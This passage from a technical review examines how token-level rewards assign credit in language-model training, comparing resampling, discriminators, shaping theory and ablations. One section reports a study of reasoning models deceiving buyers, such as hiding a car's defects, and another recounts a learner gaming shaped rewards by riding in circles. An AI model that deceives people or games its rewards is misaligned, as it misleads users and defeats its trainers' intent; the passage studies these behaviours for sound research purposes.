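| A | 0.97 | 1.00 | +0.03 | Yes |
| = P(1 + r)^t | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | Yes |

The changes add up to 0.70, because the risk of a violation rose from 0.30 before the policy wrote anything to 1. A discriminator with perfect labels would mark only the formula, which accounts for 0.03 of that rise.

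The two versions can disagree. If the policy wrote "equation" 95% of the time, the violation rate before the word would already be about 0.92, and the word would raise it by only 0.04. Replacing it with "idea" would still lower the rate by 0.84. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle et al., 2026) discusses this difference for reasoning, where a step can be logically necessary for an answer and still get no credit because the policy was going to write it anyway. The first version identifies words that developers could change to prevent the violation, while the second identifies where the violation became more likely.

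### Errors and turning points

The most direct comparison of the two locations comes from mathematics. In *Critical Tokens Matter*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2024) sampled 64 continuations from every token of 200 wrong solutions by Llama-3-8B, half from GSM8K and half from the harder MATH dataset. They defined the critical token as the first one after which no continuation reached the right answer, provided that fewer than 5% did so after any later token. They then compared it with the token that people had marked as the error.

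| | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Critical token is the marked error | 35 | 13 |
| Critical token comes earlier | 33 | 56 |
| Critical token comes later | 32 | 31 |

In one solution, the critical token was "owed". Every continuation after it was wrong, but many were correct when the policy wrote a word such as "paid" instead. Across all solutions, forcing a different token at the critical position led to a correct answer about 30% of the time.

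A critical token that comes after the error is harder to interpret. The policy could still recover after the error, so the critical token marks its last realistic chance to do so. A definition based on the largest fall in accuracy might have selected the error itself. The rates at which the two tokens differ, 65% and 87%, therefore depend partly on how the critical token is defined, although a method that penalised only the marked errors would still have missed many of the critical tokens.

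Replacing any token gives the policy another attempt, which could account for some of the recovery. *Finding the Cracks* (2026) controlled for this by also replacing random tokens. It used a method that takes less compute to find candidate critical tokens in 100 wrong solutions, and replacing those tokens improved accuracy much more than replacing random ones.

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) looked for turning points in both right and wrong answers. They had GPT-3.5 write a response to each of 30 questions per task. At every position in a response, they tried each alternative token that had a probability of at least 5% and sampled 30 continuations from it. They then used a statistical model to test whether the probabilities of the final answers changed abruptly at any position.

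| Task | Responses with an abrupt change |
|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of names | 63% |
| MMLU, multiple-choice knowledge questions | 43% |
| HotpotQA, questions that combine several facts | 32% |
| AQuA, multiple-choice mathematics | 30% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 27% |
| Writing a short story with one of two endings | 7% |
| Tracking coin flips | 0% |

Sometimes the turning point is also the visible mistake, so a reader who marks the mistake has found the turning point. In one example, the model had to identify an American actress born on 19 June 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely one until the model wrote "Mia", after which it almost always answered Mia Sara, who was born in 1967. In a GSM8K problem about electricity use, however, the likely answer depended on whether the model wrote an opening bracket or "by", and a reader would not mark a bracket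 as the error.

### Plans and calculations

A decision often spans more than one token, so *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar et al., 2025) resampled whole sentences. The study used 20 solutions to ten difficult mathematics problems by a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, with 100 continuations for each sentence. It compared the final answers when the model kept the sentence and when it wrote one with a different meaning.

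Sentences in which the model planned or expressed doubt had more influence than those in which it calculated. In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 needs. It began by multiplying five digits by four, which gives the wrong answer of 20, and its chance of success fell for several sentences. In sentence 13, it proposed converting the number to decimal first, and its chance of success rose sharply. That plan made the later calculations likely, and they produced the correct answer, 19. In the compound-interest answer, the announcement made the formula likely in the same way.

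The older way of measuring a sentence's importance is to interrupt the model and make it answer immediately. Calculations ranked as most important by that measure, because the model can't give an answer it hasn't worked out yet.

Masking gives a similar result. *Beyond Uniform Credit* (Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu, 2026) replaced spans of GSM8K solutions with padding tokens and measured each span's importance by how far the log-probability of the final answer fell. Chains of calculations were 11 times as common among the most important spans as among the least important. In a problem about dishes at a buffet, the most important span was the calculation that one sixth of 36 is 6.

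These results are compatible with those of *Thought Anchors* because the methods measure different things. Masking keeps the rest of the solution fixed, so it tests whether the answer depends on the calculation, but not whether the policy would have done the calculation anyway. If a constraint forbids giving the final amount, masking might attribute the violation to the sum that produced that amount, and resampling might attribute it to the decision to work through an example.

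Khandoga and colleagues also used their scores in training, weighting each span at between half and four times the normal weight. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K after 500 steps, averaged over three runs. The baseline, DAPO, is a variant of GRPO.

| Model | DAPO | Masking weights | Random weights | Inverted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 83.4 | 84.3 | 82.5 | 81.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 85.6 | 86.7 | 85.8 | 85.3 |
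| Llama3.2-3B | 78.2 | 78.9 | 78.1 | 76.4 |

The gains of about one point are statistically significant for only one of the three models, but the inverted weights did worst every time, which suggests that the scores carry real information. The method did not consistently help on programming problems. Khandoga and colleagues suggest that a program needs many parts to be right at once, so masking any one of them reveals little, and they acknowledge that they designed their span search for arithmetic. Many constraints, such as tone, also depend on the whole response.

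### Can a reader find the decisive text?

A discriminator could in principle learn to mark causes if its training labels came from resampling. To test how well this works, Du and colleagues sampled 50 continuations from every step of solutions by small Qwen3 models. They called a step consequential if it clearly changed the chance of reaching the solution's final answer by more than ten percentage points, and only about 2% of steps qualified.

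Two steps in these solutions look almost the same. In one, the model wondered whether it had made an error in the problem setup, and its chance of reaching its eventual answer did not change. In the other, it wondered whether the error was in the coordinates of a point, and that chance rose from about 52% to 94%.

They asked language models to find the consequential steps from the text, and also trained critics on the resampling results. Each score below is the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision over all cut-offs. Random guessing scores about 0.02. The resampling labels are noisy, so even a perfect critic could score no higher than the ceiling.

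| | Wrong solutions | Correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Trained critics | 0.28–0.30 | 0.065–0.10 |
| Ceiling | about 0.6 | 0.51–0.64 |

Judges without this training did much worse, and the best scored about a ninth of the ceiling. On wrong solutions, which are more relevant to violations, the critics' most confident choices were nearly as precise as the noise allowed. Many of those choices may have been easy, though, because the consequential step was often the one that stated the final answer, which a critic can recognise without understanding the reasoning.

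People did much better in a study of deception. Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, put four reasoning models in situations that reward misleading someone, such as selling a car with hidden defects. They sampled 50 continuations after selected sentences and looked for a sentence that raised the rate of deception by more than 30 points. The majority of readers predicted deception in 26% of cases when the passage stopped just before this sentence, and in 79% when the sentence was included. When asked to mark where the decision became clear, people often answered that it hadn't. Where the majority did choose a sentence, it matched the detected one 97% of the time.

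The models in these examples often stated their decision outright, which rarely happens at a turning point in mathematical reasoning. The test also used only traces with a sharp jump, and between 42% and 84% of deceptive traces, depending on the model, had none. A discriminator trained on resampling might therefore find an explicit announcement such as "The equation is as follows" and miss a gradual drift towards the same violation.

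### Decisions inside the model

The policy's internal state contains information that its words do not. Merrill and Srivastava trained classifiers to recognise the committing sentences in four of their situations and tested them on the fifth, using a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. Classifiers that used only the words scored 0.47 to 0.54, while those that used the policy's final-layer activations scored 0.65 to 0.71 and those that used its attention patterns scored 0.64 to 0.73.

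They also changed each model's internal state by selecting a small set of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, and replacing their activity with activity from an honest continuation. The selected heads were at most 8.3% of the total, but replacing their activity made the deceptive sentence 31% to 77% less likely in situations that weren't used to choose them. Random sets of heads usually had a much smaller effect. However, the evidence is about the committing sentence, not an earlier hidden plan.

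Researchers disagree about how much a model decides in advance. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that models choose their outcome as they write, because turning points can fall at brackets and other minor tokens. A language model that writes "hole" instead of "hotel" might change the story to fit, whereas a person who made that slip wouldn't. But Anthropic researchers reported in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku can prepare a rhyme before writing the line that ends with it. After a line ending in "grab it", the model had an internal representation of "rabbit" before the next line began. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model wrote a line ending in "habit".

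*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) explains what resampling can show about such plans. If researchers start many runs from the same text, every run begins with the model in the same state. Any differences between the runs must come from sampling the next tokens, so they can't be evidence of different hidden choices beforehand. The shared state can still strongly favour one outcome, as it did with "rabbit".

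A strong plan makes the violation likely whatever the next few words are. If reading the request were enough to commit the policy to giving a formula, the violation rate would be high from the start, and no token in the response would deserve much credit for raising it. Du and colleagues saw something similar when they added a hint about the desired answer to 100 questions about who was in the wrong in a dispute. The share of responses containing at least one consequential step fell from 58% to 15% with the hint, because the prompt had usually settled the answer already.

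### Noise, cost and the choice of alternative

Resampling estimates can be unreliable, even though resampling is often treated as the ground truth for other methods. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* repeated the measurement on GSM8K with the same text, random seeds and requests, at tokens where the policy's two most likely candidates had similar probabilities. The two runs disagreed on whether the effect was positive, negative or zero for 9% to 23% of the tokens with a nonzero estimate in at least one run.

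The cause is rounding. The hardware adds numbers in an order that depends on what else it is processing, and a different order gives slightly different probabilities, which can change a sampled word. Most researchers also re-feed the text, submitting the partial response as a new prompt instead of restoring the stored calculations from the original run. Re-feeding added another 14 to 28 percentage points of disagreement. Batch-invariant kernels, which do the arithmetic in the same order regardless of other requests, eliminated both kinds of disagreement in the configuration tested.

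Most of the disagreements were between zero and a small effect. Reversals between helpful and harmful made up at most 6.2% of cases, and the errors roughly cancelled on average. The errors matter more when researchers select individual tokens. When the original run was compared with a re-fed run, the tokens above a threshold in both runs made up 34% to 90% of those above it in either run, compared with 63% to 96% for an exact repeat.

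Identical runs are also not necessarily accurate ones, because other random seeds would produce other continuations. If the true violation rates after the two tokens are a and b, and each gets M independent continuations, then:

standard error = √([a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / M)

For "A" and "Multiply", with rates of 1.00 and 0.90, the standard error of the difference is about 0.04 with 50 continuations and 0.15 with four. Four continuations are therefore too few to detect this effect of 0.10, but they would usually be enough for "equation", whose effect of 0.84 has a standard error of 0.19. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) notes that later work by Bigelow and others attributed much of the apparent change from token to token to sampling noise. Its own experiments compared continuing from a point in a solution with spending the same total number of tokens on fresh attempts. Only one of 178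 cases had a point in the solution whose value the fresh attempts couldn't match.

Sampling more continuations reduces the noise but takes more compute. Testing two tokens at each of 500 positions, with 50 continuations per token, takes 50,000 continuations for one response. Bigelow and colleagues needed about a million tokens per response. Merrill and Srivastava tested only 14 or 15 sentences per trace, using a search that concentrates on the sharpest changes, and still generated 91.5 billion tokens for 100,000 traces.

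Hu proposes predicting the credit cheaply and replaying only a random sample of actions to correct the predictions. If an action has a probability p of being replayed, its corrected credit is:

credit = prediction + (replay result − prediction) / p, if replayed

credit = prediction, otherwise

Suppose a discriminator predicts a credit of 0.10 for "equation", the replay result is 0.63 and p is 0.25. The corrected credit is 2.22 a quarter of the time and 0.10 otherwise, which averages 0.63. The method is right on average even if the discriminator is wrong, but a poor prediction makes individual credits very noisy. *CREDO* supports this with proofs and a small worked model, but it does not include results from training language models.

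A token's estimated effect also depends on which alternative replaces it. Forcing "formula" instead of "equation" would leave the violation rate at about 0.96, so "equation" would seem to have no effect. Bogdan and colleagues avoid this by counting only replacements that differ in meaning. But if the policy almost always writes the same thing at that point, few replacements will qualify, and the estimate becomes noisy again.

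For some violations, no single replacement matters much. If a story exceeds its word limit by 80 words, each sentence may have raised the risk by only a few points. A violation can also have two independent causes, such as an announcement at the start and another in the middle, either of which would have led to a formula. Replacing them one at a time would make both look harmless, like the repeated "ride" in a leave-one-out test.

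### Is penalising the visible text enough?

Advocates of relevance discriminators can accept this and still argue that training can work without finding the original cause. Suppose a penalty on formulas cuts the chance of writing one after "The equation" from 0.96 to 0.10 and changes nothing else. If the policy still writes "equation" a quarter of the time, the chance of a violation, measured just before that word, falls from 33% to about 12%. When the policy does write "equation", it now usually describes the equation in words.

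The text that shows the violation is also a safer target for the penalty, because a formula breaks the rule wherever the ban applies. Penalising the word "equation", which is allowed, would discourage answers that mention an equation and explain it without symbols. A discriminator can find the formula in one pass, and the response-level advantage in *Rubrics to Tokens* still applies part of the penalty to the word that announces it.

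This reply is convincing when the policy still has a good alternative at the last moment, such as writing "pedal" instead of "ride", or "Multiply the starting amount" instead of "A =". It is much weaker when the earlier text has left no good alternative. If a story must stay under 100 words and end with a question, a policy that has written 99 words without one can no longer meet both constraints. It needed to shorten the description of the park, but the penalty falls on the last sentence, where the failure is visible.

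*Rubrics to Tokens* did not compare its penalties with penalties on earlier, causal tokens. Developers could make this comparison by training one policy with a discriminator and another with credits from resampling, using the same prompts and the same total weight on token rewards. The ban on formulas and the short story with a closing question would be good tests. If the case for penalising visible text is right, the policy trained with the discriminator should perform about as well as the other on the first and clearly worse on the second.

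## Do token-level rewards change what training optimises?

Extra rewards can change which behaviour earns the most, even when each reward seems sensible. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a cyclist who loses one point for each move and gets 100 points for reaching a goal. To speed up learning, a developer adds three points for each move towards the goal. A move forward now earns two points and a move back loses one, so riding back and forth forever earns more than reaching the goal. Klassen also cites a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, who rewarded a learning program for cycling towards a goal but did not punish it for cycling away. The program rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

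Token rewards carry a similar risk. *TLCR*, for example, led the policy to write longer responses when training used only the positive rewards.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to add rewards without changing the best policy. Each situation s gets a number Φ(s), its potential, and each action earns the change in potential:

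extra reward = γΦ(next situation) − Φ(current situation)

The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less, but we can set it to 1 for text. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and every finished response must have the same potential, usually zero.

The proof for text is short. When we add up the extra rewards over a response, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel:

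total extra reward = Φ(finished response) − Φ(prompt) = −Φ(prompt)

This total is the same for every response to the prompt, so it doesn't change which response is best. The cancellation also works from any point within a response. After "Lila didn't just", the expected future reward changes by the same amount whether the next token is "ride" or "pedal", so the choice between them doesn't change.

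For the cyclist, the potential could rise by three with each step towards the goal. A step back would then lose three points on top of the usual one point per step, so a step forward and back would lose two points overall.

Shaping of this kind can still make learning faster. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several algorithms that learn to estimate future rewards, this shaping has the same effect as giving the learner better or worse initial estimates. Ng and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions about the problem, any other added reward can change the best policy.

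### Redistributing the reward

Developers can also move the existing reward to earlier actions instead of adding to it. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) trains a model to predict the total reward from a complete sequence of actions, then divides the reward according to how much each action contributed to the prediction. The paper proves that the best policies stay the same as long as the redistributed rewards for every sequence add up to the original total, even if the division is poor or random.

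A good division makes learning much faster. The ideal division gives each token the change in expected final reward that it causes, which counterfactual resampling estimates. The expected future reward is then zero after every token, because each token has already received credit for what it makes likely. This lets training use a token's immediate reward alone, while any other division requires it to account for later rewards too.

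Arjona-Medina and colleagues considered using integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation to divide the reward, but preferred the difference between successive predictions. The two attribution methods use information from later in the sequence, which can make an action's reward vary a lot from one sequence to another.

They also warn that later situations can "explain away" the action that caused the reward. If a model can predict a violation from the formula in a finished answer, it can do so without the words that led to the formula, so those words may get no credit. A relevance discriminator learns to exclude these words because its labels mark only the visible violation.

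### The theorem for additive attributions

Koo and colleagues argue that token rewards from any additive attribution, such as Shapley values, leave the best policy unchanged. They define the potential of a partial response as the sum of its token scores multiplied by a weight w. Each new token therefore changes the potential by w times its score, which is the extra reward for that token.

However, this construction works for any token scores. A bonus of +1 for every comma is also a change in potential, if the potential is the number of commas so far, but it would teach the policy to fill its responses with commas. The theorem doesn't cover this bonus because the potential must be the same for all finished responses, and here it varies with the number of commas. Koo and colleagues don't check this condition in their proof, and their potential usually doesn't meet it either.

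Their conclusion still holds if the scores for each response add up to its reward R minus a baseline that is the same for every response to the prompt. The total is then:

R + w(R − baseline) = (1 + w)R − w × baseline

If w is positive, this ranks responses in the same order as R. It can still change the result if training also penalises the policy for moving away from the original model, as theirs does, because a larger reward makes the penalty matter less.

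Leave-one-out scores are not additive, which can remove the penalty for a violation. They total −1 for a story that uses "ride" once but zero for one that uses it twice. A policy trained only on the total would therefore have no reason to prefer a story without the word to one that uses it twice. Shapley values total −1 in both violating stories.

The softmax that Koo and colleagues apply to the scores keeps the total reward the same even if the attribution is completely wrong, so the theorem is not evidence that the right tokens get the credit. The theorem also describes only the best possible policy, and they acknowledge it doesn't guarantee that training will find a better one.

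### Immediate and future credit

These results assume that training adds up rewards over time, so a penalty on the last token also counts against the earlier choices that led to it. Koo and colleagues meet this assumption by using Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which bases each token's advantage on the rewards that follow it. Grad2Reward adds up the later rewards directly.

*Rubrics to Tokens* adds each token's standardised score to that token's advantage. For example, a penalty on a formula makes the formula less likely but does not directly affect the words before it. The token-level term therefore trains each token choice on its own score and ignores the scores of later tokens.

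In a simpler version of the compound-interest example, the policy writes a ten-token answer that begins with "The equation" half the time and "The idea" the other half. Later, it either writes a formula, which we treat as a single token, or explains the calculation in words. It writes the formula 90% of the time after "equation" and 10% of the time after "idea".

The table shows the average credit for the two opening words under different rules. Only the difference between the two credits matters, because training can make one word more likely only by making the other less likely. In the standardised rows, the discriminator gives the formula a relevance of 1 and everything else 0, and a response without a formula gets no token-level credit.

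| Credit for the opening word | "equation" | "idea" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own score, with a penalty of −1 on the formula | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of its own and later scores | −0.90 | −0.10 | −0.80 |
| Change in the expected score | −0.40 | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Half the standardised token-level advantage | +0.15 | +0.02 | +0.13 |
| Response-level advantage from GRPO | −0.80 | +0.80 | −1.60 |
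| Response-level advantage plus half the token-level one | −0.65 | +0.82 | −1.47 |

The policy learns nothing about how to begin a response from immediate scores alone. Standardised scores favour the wrong opening, because every token in a failing response except the formula gets a small positive advantage. "Equation" gets this advantage more often because it leads to more failing responses.

The response-level advantage fixes the problem here. Half of all responses fail, so in a large group every token in a failed response gets −1 and every token in a successful one gets +1. "Equation" usually gets −1, and the combined difference still strongly disfavours it.

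But this repair needs both passing and failing responses in the group. Suppose the prompt also has a word limit that every response exceeds, and training uses all-or-nothing scoring, so every response-level advantage is zero. If the discriminator gives every token the same relevance for the word limit, averaging over the two constraints leaves a difference of about +0.07 in favour of "equation". Token-level rewards are supposed to help most in groups like this.

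Learning the wrong lesson matters more when the opening leaves the policy no good way to continue than when it can still avoid the formula after writing "equation".

### What standardising does to the other tokens

The bonus for "equation" comes from subtracting the response's mean. If a response has T tokens and the discriminator marks m of them equally and gives the rest zero, the token-level advantages in a failing response are:

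marked token = −√((T − m)/m)

other token = +√(m/(T − m))

With one marked token out of ten, these values are −3 and +0.33, as in the earlier example. In a response that meets the constraint, the signs reverse. For example, if four tokens in a 100-token story mention a required bicycle, each gets +4.90 and every other token gets −0.20. When all the responses in a group meet every constraint, the response-level advantage is zero, so the negative token values make training discourage most of the text even though nothing is wrong with it.

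For many tokens, this does little lasting damage. If a token doesn't affect whether the response passes, both it and its alternatives will appear in passing and failing responses. The policy gets roughly the same average bonus or penalty whichever token it chooses, so on average training doesn't favour one over another. The error is systematic for tokens that influence the outcome but aren't part of the visible violation.

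Standardised advantages also sum to zero over each response. If training treated them as rewards and credited each token with the sum from that token onward, the total reward for every response would stay the same, and the theorem in *RUDDER* would guarantee that the best policy also stayed the same. *Rubrics to Tokens* uses them directly as advantages, so it loses this guarantee.

Dividing by the standard deviation causes a separate problem because it magnifies tiny differences, which is also how they became a training signal for a cheerful tone. The size of the relevance score cancels out of the formulas above, so when the other nine tokens score zero, a token with a relevance of 0.02 gets the same −3 as one with a relevance of 0.9.

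This matters because a correct map is close to zero everywhere when a response obeys a ban or lacks a required element. Suppose a story should mention a bicycle but doesn't, and the discriminator gives "wheels" a relevance of 0.02 and everything else zero. "Wheels" then gets the full penalty of −3, although it may be the word closest to what the user wanted. As the policy learns to obey bans, more responses will also get their entire token-level signal for the ban from such small differences. Random errors should average out over many responses, but if the discriminator regularly gives certain words slightly higher scores, training will keep rewarding or penalising those words.

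The published formula has no stabilising constant in the denominator. Adding a typical one, such as 0.000001, would prevent division by zero but not solve this problem, because it is much smaller than the standard deviation in the "wheels" example, which is 0.006. A constant of 0.1 would reduce the penalty from −3 to about −0.17. Developers could also ignore any map whose highest score is below a threshold.

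### How CoCA preserves the credit for each constraint

Zhu and colleagues avoid both side effects. Because CoCA's weights are positive and average 1, each constraint's total credit is unchanged and no token gets credit with the opposite sign. When a response breaks the ban on formulas, for example, the penalty never makes another token more likely. Small differences in divergence also produce only small differences in weight. If one token in ten has a divergence of 0.02 and the rest have zero, its weight is only about 1.09 when β is 5.

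In the compound-interest example, suppose adding the ban changes the predictions only where the policy chooses between the formula and words, with a divergence of 0.275. Every other token, including "equation", then gets a weight of 0.77. "Equation" still gets less credit than "idea", and the difference is 77% of what it would be with uniform credit. CoCA doesn't add up later credits either, but its budget depends on the outcome of the whole response, so each token's credit partly reflects what followed.

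Zhu and colleagues use their first proposition to describe what uniform credit loses. They assume that each constraint has an ideal set of token credits whose average equals its budget. Ordinary rubric training replaces each set with its average and then adds the averages together. The squared error per token, added over the constraints, is:

error = sum over constraints of the variance of the ideal credits across tokens

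Suppose a ban has a budget of −0.125 and the ideal credit falls entirely on one token in a 100-token response. That token should get −12.5 and the others zero, so the variance of the credit across tokens is about 1.55. If the ideal credit were spread evenly, the variance would be zero and uniform credit would match it exactly.

Adding the constraints together also loses information, because positive and negative budgets can cancel out. The proposition holds for any ideal credits with the right averages, whether they fall on the formula or on "equation", so developers cannot use it to choose between the two.

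Their third proposition is the guarantee that CoCA gives irrelevant tokens less credit than an even split would, if the relevant ones have the higher average divergence and β is small enough. The limit on β is needed because CoCA takes the exponential of each score, so a few large scores can dominate the result. The proof compares the average exponential over the two sets of tokens:

relevant average ≥ exp(β × mean relevant divergence)

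irrelevant average ≤ exp(β × mean irrelevant divergence + β² × range² / 8)

The last term limits how much a few unusually high scores can raise the average for irrelevant tokens. If β times the difference between the means exceeds this term, relevant tokens must receive more weight on average than irrelevant ones.

A large β can make CoCA worse than splitting credit evenly. Suppose ten of 100 tokens are relevant and each has a divergence of 0.05. Five of the irrelevant tokens have a divergence of 0.6 and the other 85 have zero. The relevant tokens have the higher average, 0.05 against 0.033, but with a β of 5 the irrelevant ones get about 94% of the credit, compared with 90% under an even split. The condition guarantees an improvement only if β is below about 0.37.

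The proposition covers only how credit is divided and does not prove that the policy will earn more reward. It also counts any credit on "equation" as wasted unless "equation" is among the relevant tokens.

### Learning the value of each token

Adding a score directly to a token's advantage is sound if the score already includes the token's effect on the future. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models*, try to learn such a score, known as an action value or Q-value. Their model, Q-RM, gives each token a score Z based on the token and the text before it. It learns from pairs of chosen and rejected responses without any token labels:

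probability that people prefer the chosen response = σ(0.2 × (mean Z of chosen − mean Z of rejected) − 2)

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Chen and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, Z rises and falls with the token's action value. Training can then use Z without adding up later scores.

The main assumption is that the best policy almost always has one clear choice for the next token. This allows the derivation to drop a term that sums scores over the whole vocabulary. The derivation also uses the constant 2 in place of a quantity that varies between preference pairs. After these changes, the formula looks like one for training ordinary token rewards whose average predicts people's preferences. The pairs constrain only the averages over whole responses, so the formula by itself doesn't show that a token's score includes its future effects.

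Even a perfect Q-RM would give different credit from resampling, because Q-RM estimates what happens if the best policy finishes the response, while resampling uses the current policy. After "The equation", the current policy usually continues with a formula, but the best policy could explain the calculation in words, so Q-RM might not penalise "equation". It would penalise an opening only if that opening left no equally good continuation.

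Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with several reward models, all based on the same 70-billion-parameter model and preference data. One, PGG-RM, also learns token scores from averages over responses but uses them as ordinary rewards. REINFORCE is a simpler training algorithm than PPO. The table shows average accuracy on GSM8K and MATH, and how often a judge preferred the policy's responses to GPT-4's on AlpacaEval.

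| Algorithm | Reward model | Mathematics | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | One score per response | 46.7% | 24.5% |
| PPO | PGG-RM | 48.5% | 28.9% |
| PPO | Q-RM | 52.6% | 27.2% |
| REINFORCE | One score per response | 48.6% | 26.4% |
| REINFORCE | PGG-RM | 47.1% | 26.4% |
| REINFORCE | Q-RM | 53.3% | 29.3% |

Q-RM was clearly the best in mathematics. The AlpacaEval results are less certain, since the standard errors are about 1.4 points and PGG-RM scored higher with PPO. On GSM8K, the reward model that gives one score per response was better than Q-RM at identifying the preferred response, but it trained a worse policy. Judging whole responses well is therefore not enough to make a reward model good for training.

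Q-RM standardises its scores over all the responses in a training batch. A token in a poor response can therefore get a low score even if every other token in that response also scores badly, and small differences between tokens are not exaggerated when a response's scores are nearly uniform. But Q-RM gives each token a single score for overall quality. To apply it to a ban on formulas, developers would need to include the constraint in the model's input and train it on pairs in which one response obeys the ban and the other breaks it.

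## Do the gains come from crediting the right tokens, and do they last?

Training with a relevance map can improve a policy even if the map is wrong. The extra rewards might make training steadier, or give the policy something to learn from when every response in a group gets the same score. Researchers test whether it matters which tokens get the credit by changing the token weights and keeping the rest of the training the same.

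### Replacing the discriminator's scores

*Rubrics to Tokens* made this comparison with Qwen3-4B-Instruct and all-or-nothing scoring. One run gave each token a random weight between 0 and 1, and another gave every token the same weight. Two more used discriminators, one trained on labels from the simpler prompt to find the most specific relevant passages, and the other on labels from the full labelling scheme. The table shows the percentage of prompts on which the policy met every constraint.

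| Token weights | IFEval | IFBench | MulDimIF | AdvancedIF | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 83.4 | 31.0 | 56.1 | 44.3 | 53.7 |
| Random | 70.4 | 33.0 | 61.8 | 46.5 | 52.9 |
| Uniform | 83.0 | 33.0 | 74.3 | 47.3 | 59.4 |
| Simple labels | 85.0 | 31.0 | 75.1 | 46.2 | 59.3 |
| Full labels | 85.2 | 34.7 | 76.8 | 47.5 | 61.0 |

With random weights, the policy ended 13 points below the untrained model on IFEval. But this is weak evidence that the discriminator finds violations, because random weights are not a neutral substitute. Standardising them within the response stretches them to a range of about −1.7 to +1.7. With one constraint, a token's advantage could therefore rise or fall at random by up to 0.87, about the size of a typical response-level advantage.

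Uniform weights become zero when standardised, so the run that uses them is ordinary training without a token-level term. Training with the full labels scored 0.2 to 2.5 points higher. This shows that adding this discriminator helped, but not that the gain came from crediting the right tokens.

The simple labels also taught a discriminator to locate relevant text, but on average using it did no better than using no discriminator. The full scheme did better on all four benchmarks, even though it often does less to locate the relevant text. For a constraint such as writing in capital letters, it marks the whole response, which ideally cancels out the token-level term and leaves the constraint to the response-level reward. Part of the gain may therefore come from not singling out tokens when a constraint applies to the whole text. Developers could test this by keeping the simple labels but removing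 such constraints from the token-level term.

Small differences in this table call for caution. Each run has seven published results, counting the scores for individual constraints. The run with simple labels and the run that pooled tokens across responses have identical scores on four of the seven. The random and uniform runs also have identical scores on both IFBench measures. These matches could be coincidences or copying errors.

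### Moving the same weights to other tokens

Zhu and colleagues used a better control for CoCA. They moved each response's weights to random positions, which changed where the credit went but not how unevenly it was spread. They also tested a single map for all criteria, made by averaging the selected criteria's weights. The scores are averages over the seven medical and scientific benchmarks.

| Training | Average score |
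|---|---|
| CoCA, with a map for each criterion | 64.5 |
| One shared map | 61.7 |
| Uniform credit | 60.3 |
| CoCA's weights, shuffled | 53.1 |
| Untrained model | 55.3 |

Shuffling the weights made the policy worse than the untrained model on six of the seven benchmarks, so their unevenness alone can't explain CoCA's gain. This is evidence against the explanation that token weighting helps by controlling the variance of training updates, which could in principle work regardless of which tokens get the most weight. *ARCA* (2026) interprets token weighting partly this way.

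However, the 11.4-point gap between CoCA and the shuffled version overstates the value of a correct map. Over many shuffles, each position's weight averages 1, so shuffled credit amounts to uniform credit plus noise. The noise accounts for 7.2 points of the gap, and CoCA's map improves on uniform credit by the other 4.2.

Random noise is also a different problem from a map that makes the same mistake every time. Khandoga and colleagues tested inverted weights, which are closer to a consistent mistake, on school mathematics. The inverted weights did worse than random ones for all three models.

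The shared map kept only a third of the 4.2-point gain, which suggests that it matters which criterion each token gets credit for. But this version also gave all tokens in a response advantages of the same sign, because it redistributed the combined advantage instead of each criterion's budget. Swapping the two selected criteria's maps while keeping their budgets separate would isolate the effect of matching each map to its criterion.

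CoCA's gains could also come from putting more credit on positions where the policy is undecided, whether or not those positions are relevant to the criterion. When the preceding text almost fully determines a token, adding a criterion to the prompt can hardly change its probability, so the credit shifts toward less certain positions. Researchers could test whether this explains the gains by computing the maps with a criterion taken from an unrelated question. If most of the gain remained, relevance would not be the main cause.

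*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) provides further evidence that it matters which tokens get credit. It compares two methods, MRTPO and GDPO, that calculate the same advantage for each reward and differ only in how they assign it to tokens. MRTPO, which assigns it at the token level, scored 2.4 and 3.2 points higher than GDPO on IFBench and was 1.3 and 1.6 points more accurate at writing database queries. The gains were larger for instruction following, where each prompt had five to thirteen rewards, than for the database task, which had three. This fits the paper's explanation that when every token gets equal credit for every reward, adding rewards increases the share of each token's credit that comes from unrelated ones. However, the two tasks also differ in many other ways.

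### Where P2T's gain comes from

P2T adds a score for each reasoning step to ordinary training and divides that score among the step's tokens. Wu and colleagues measured the effect of each addition with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Average accuracy was 48.0% with the outcome reward alone, 50.6% when every token also received its step's score, and 53.8% when P2T's token weights divided that score. The step scores therefore account for 2.6 points of the 5.8-point gain, and dividing them among tokens accounts for 3.2.

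Even the first 2.6 points may not require information about individual steps. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) points out that weighting whole responses differently could produce some of the same updates as token-level rewards. For example, if every step of a response scores −0.6, the step rewards act like a single penalty on the response. Giving every token the average of its response's step scores would show how much of the gain depends on scoring steps separately.

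The 3.2-point gain from the token weights is surprisingly large, since the weights add only about 1% to the total reward in a 50-token step. Accuracy was still 53.5% at half the default strength and 53.2% at twice the default. Such a small adjustment might be enough if it reaches a few decisive tokens, but this should be tested against random weights of the same size. The closest existing control used the end-of-turn marker as the null token, which removed the whole benefit.

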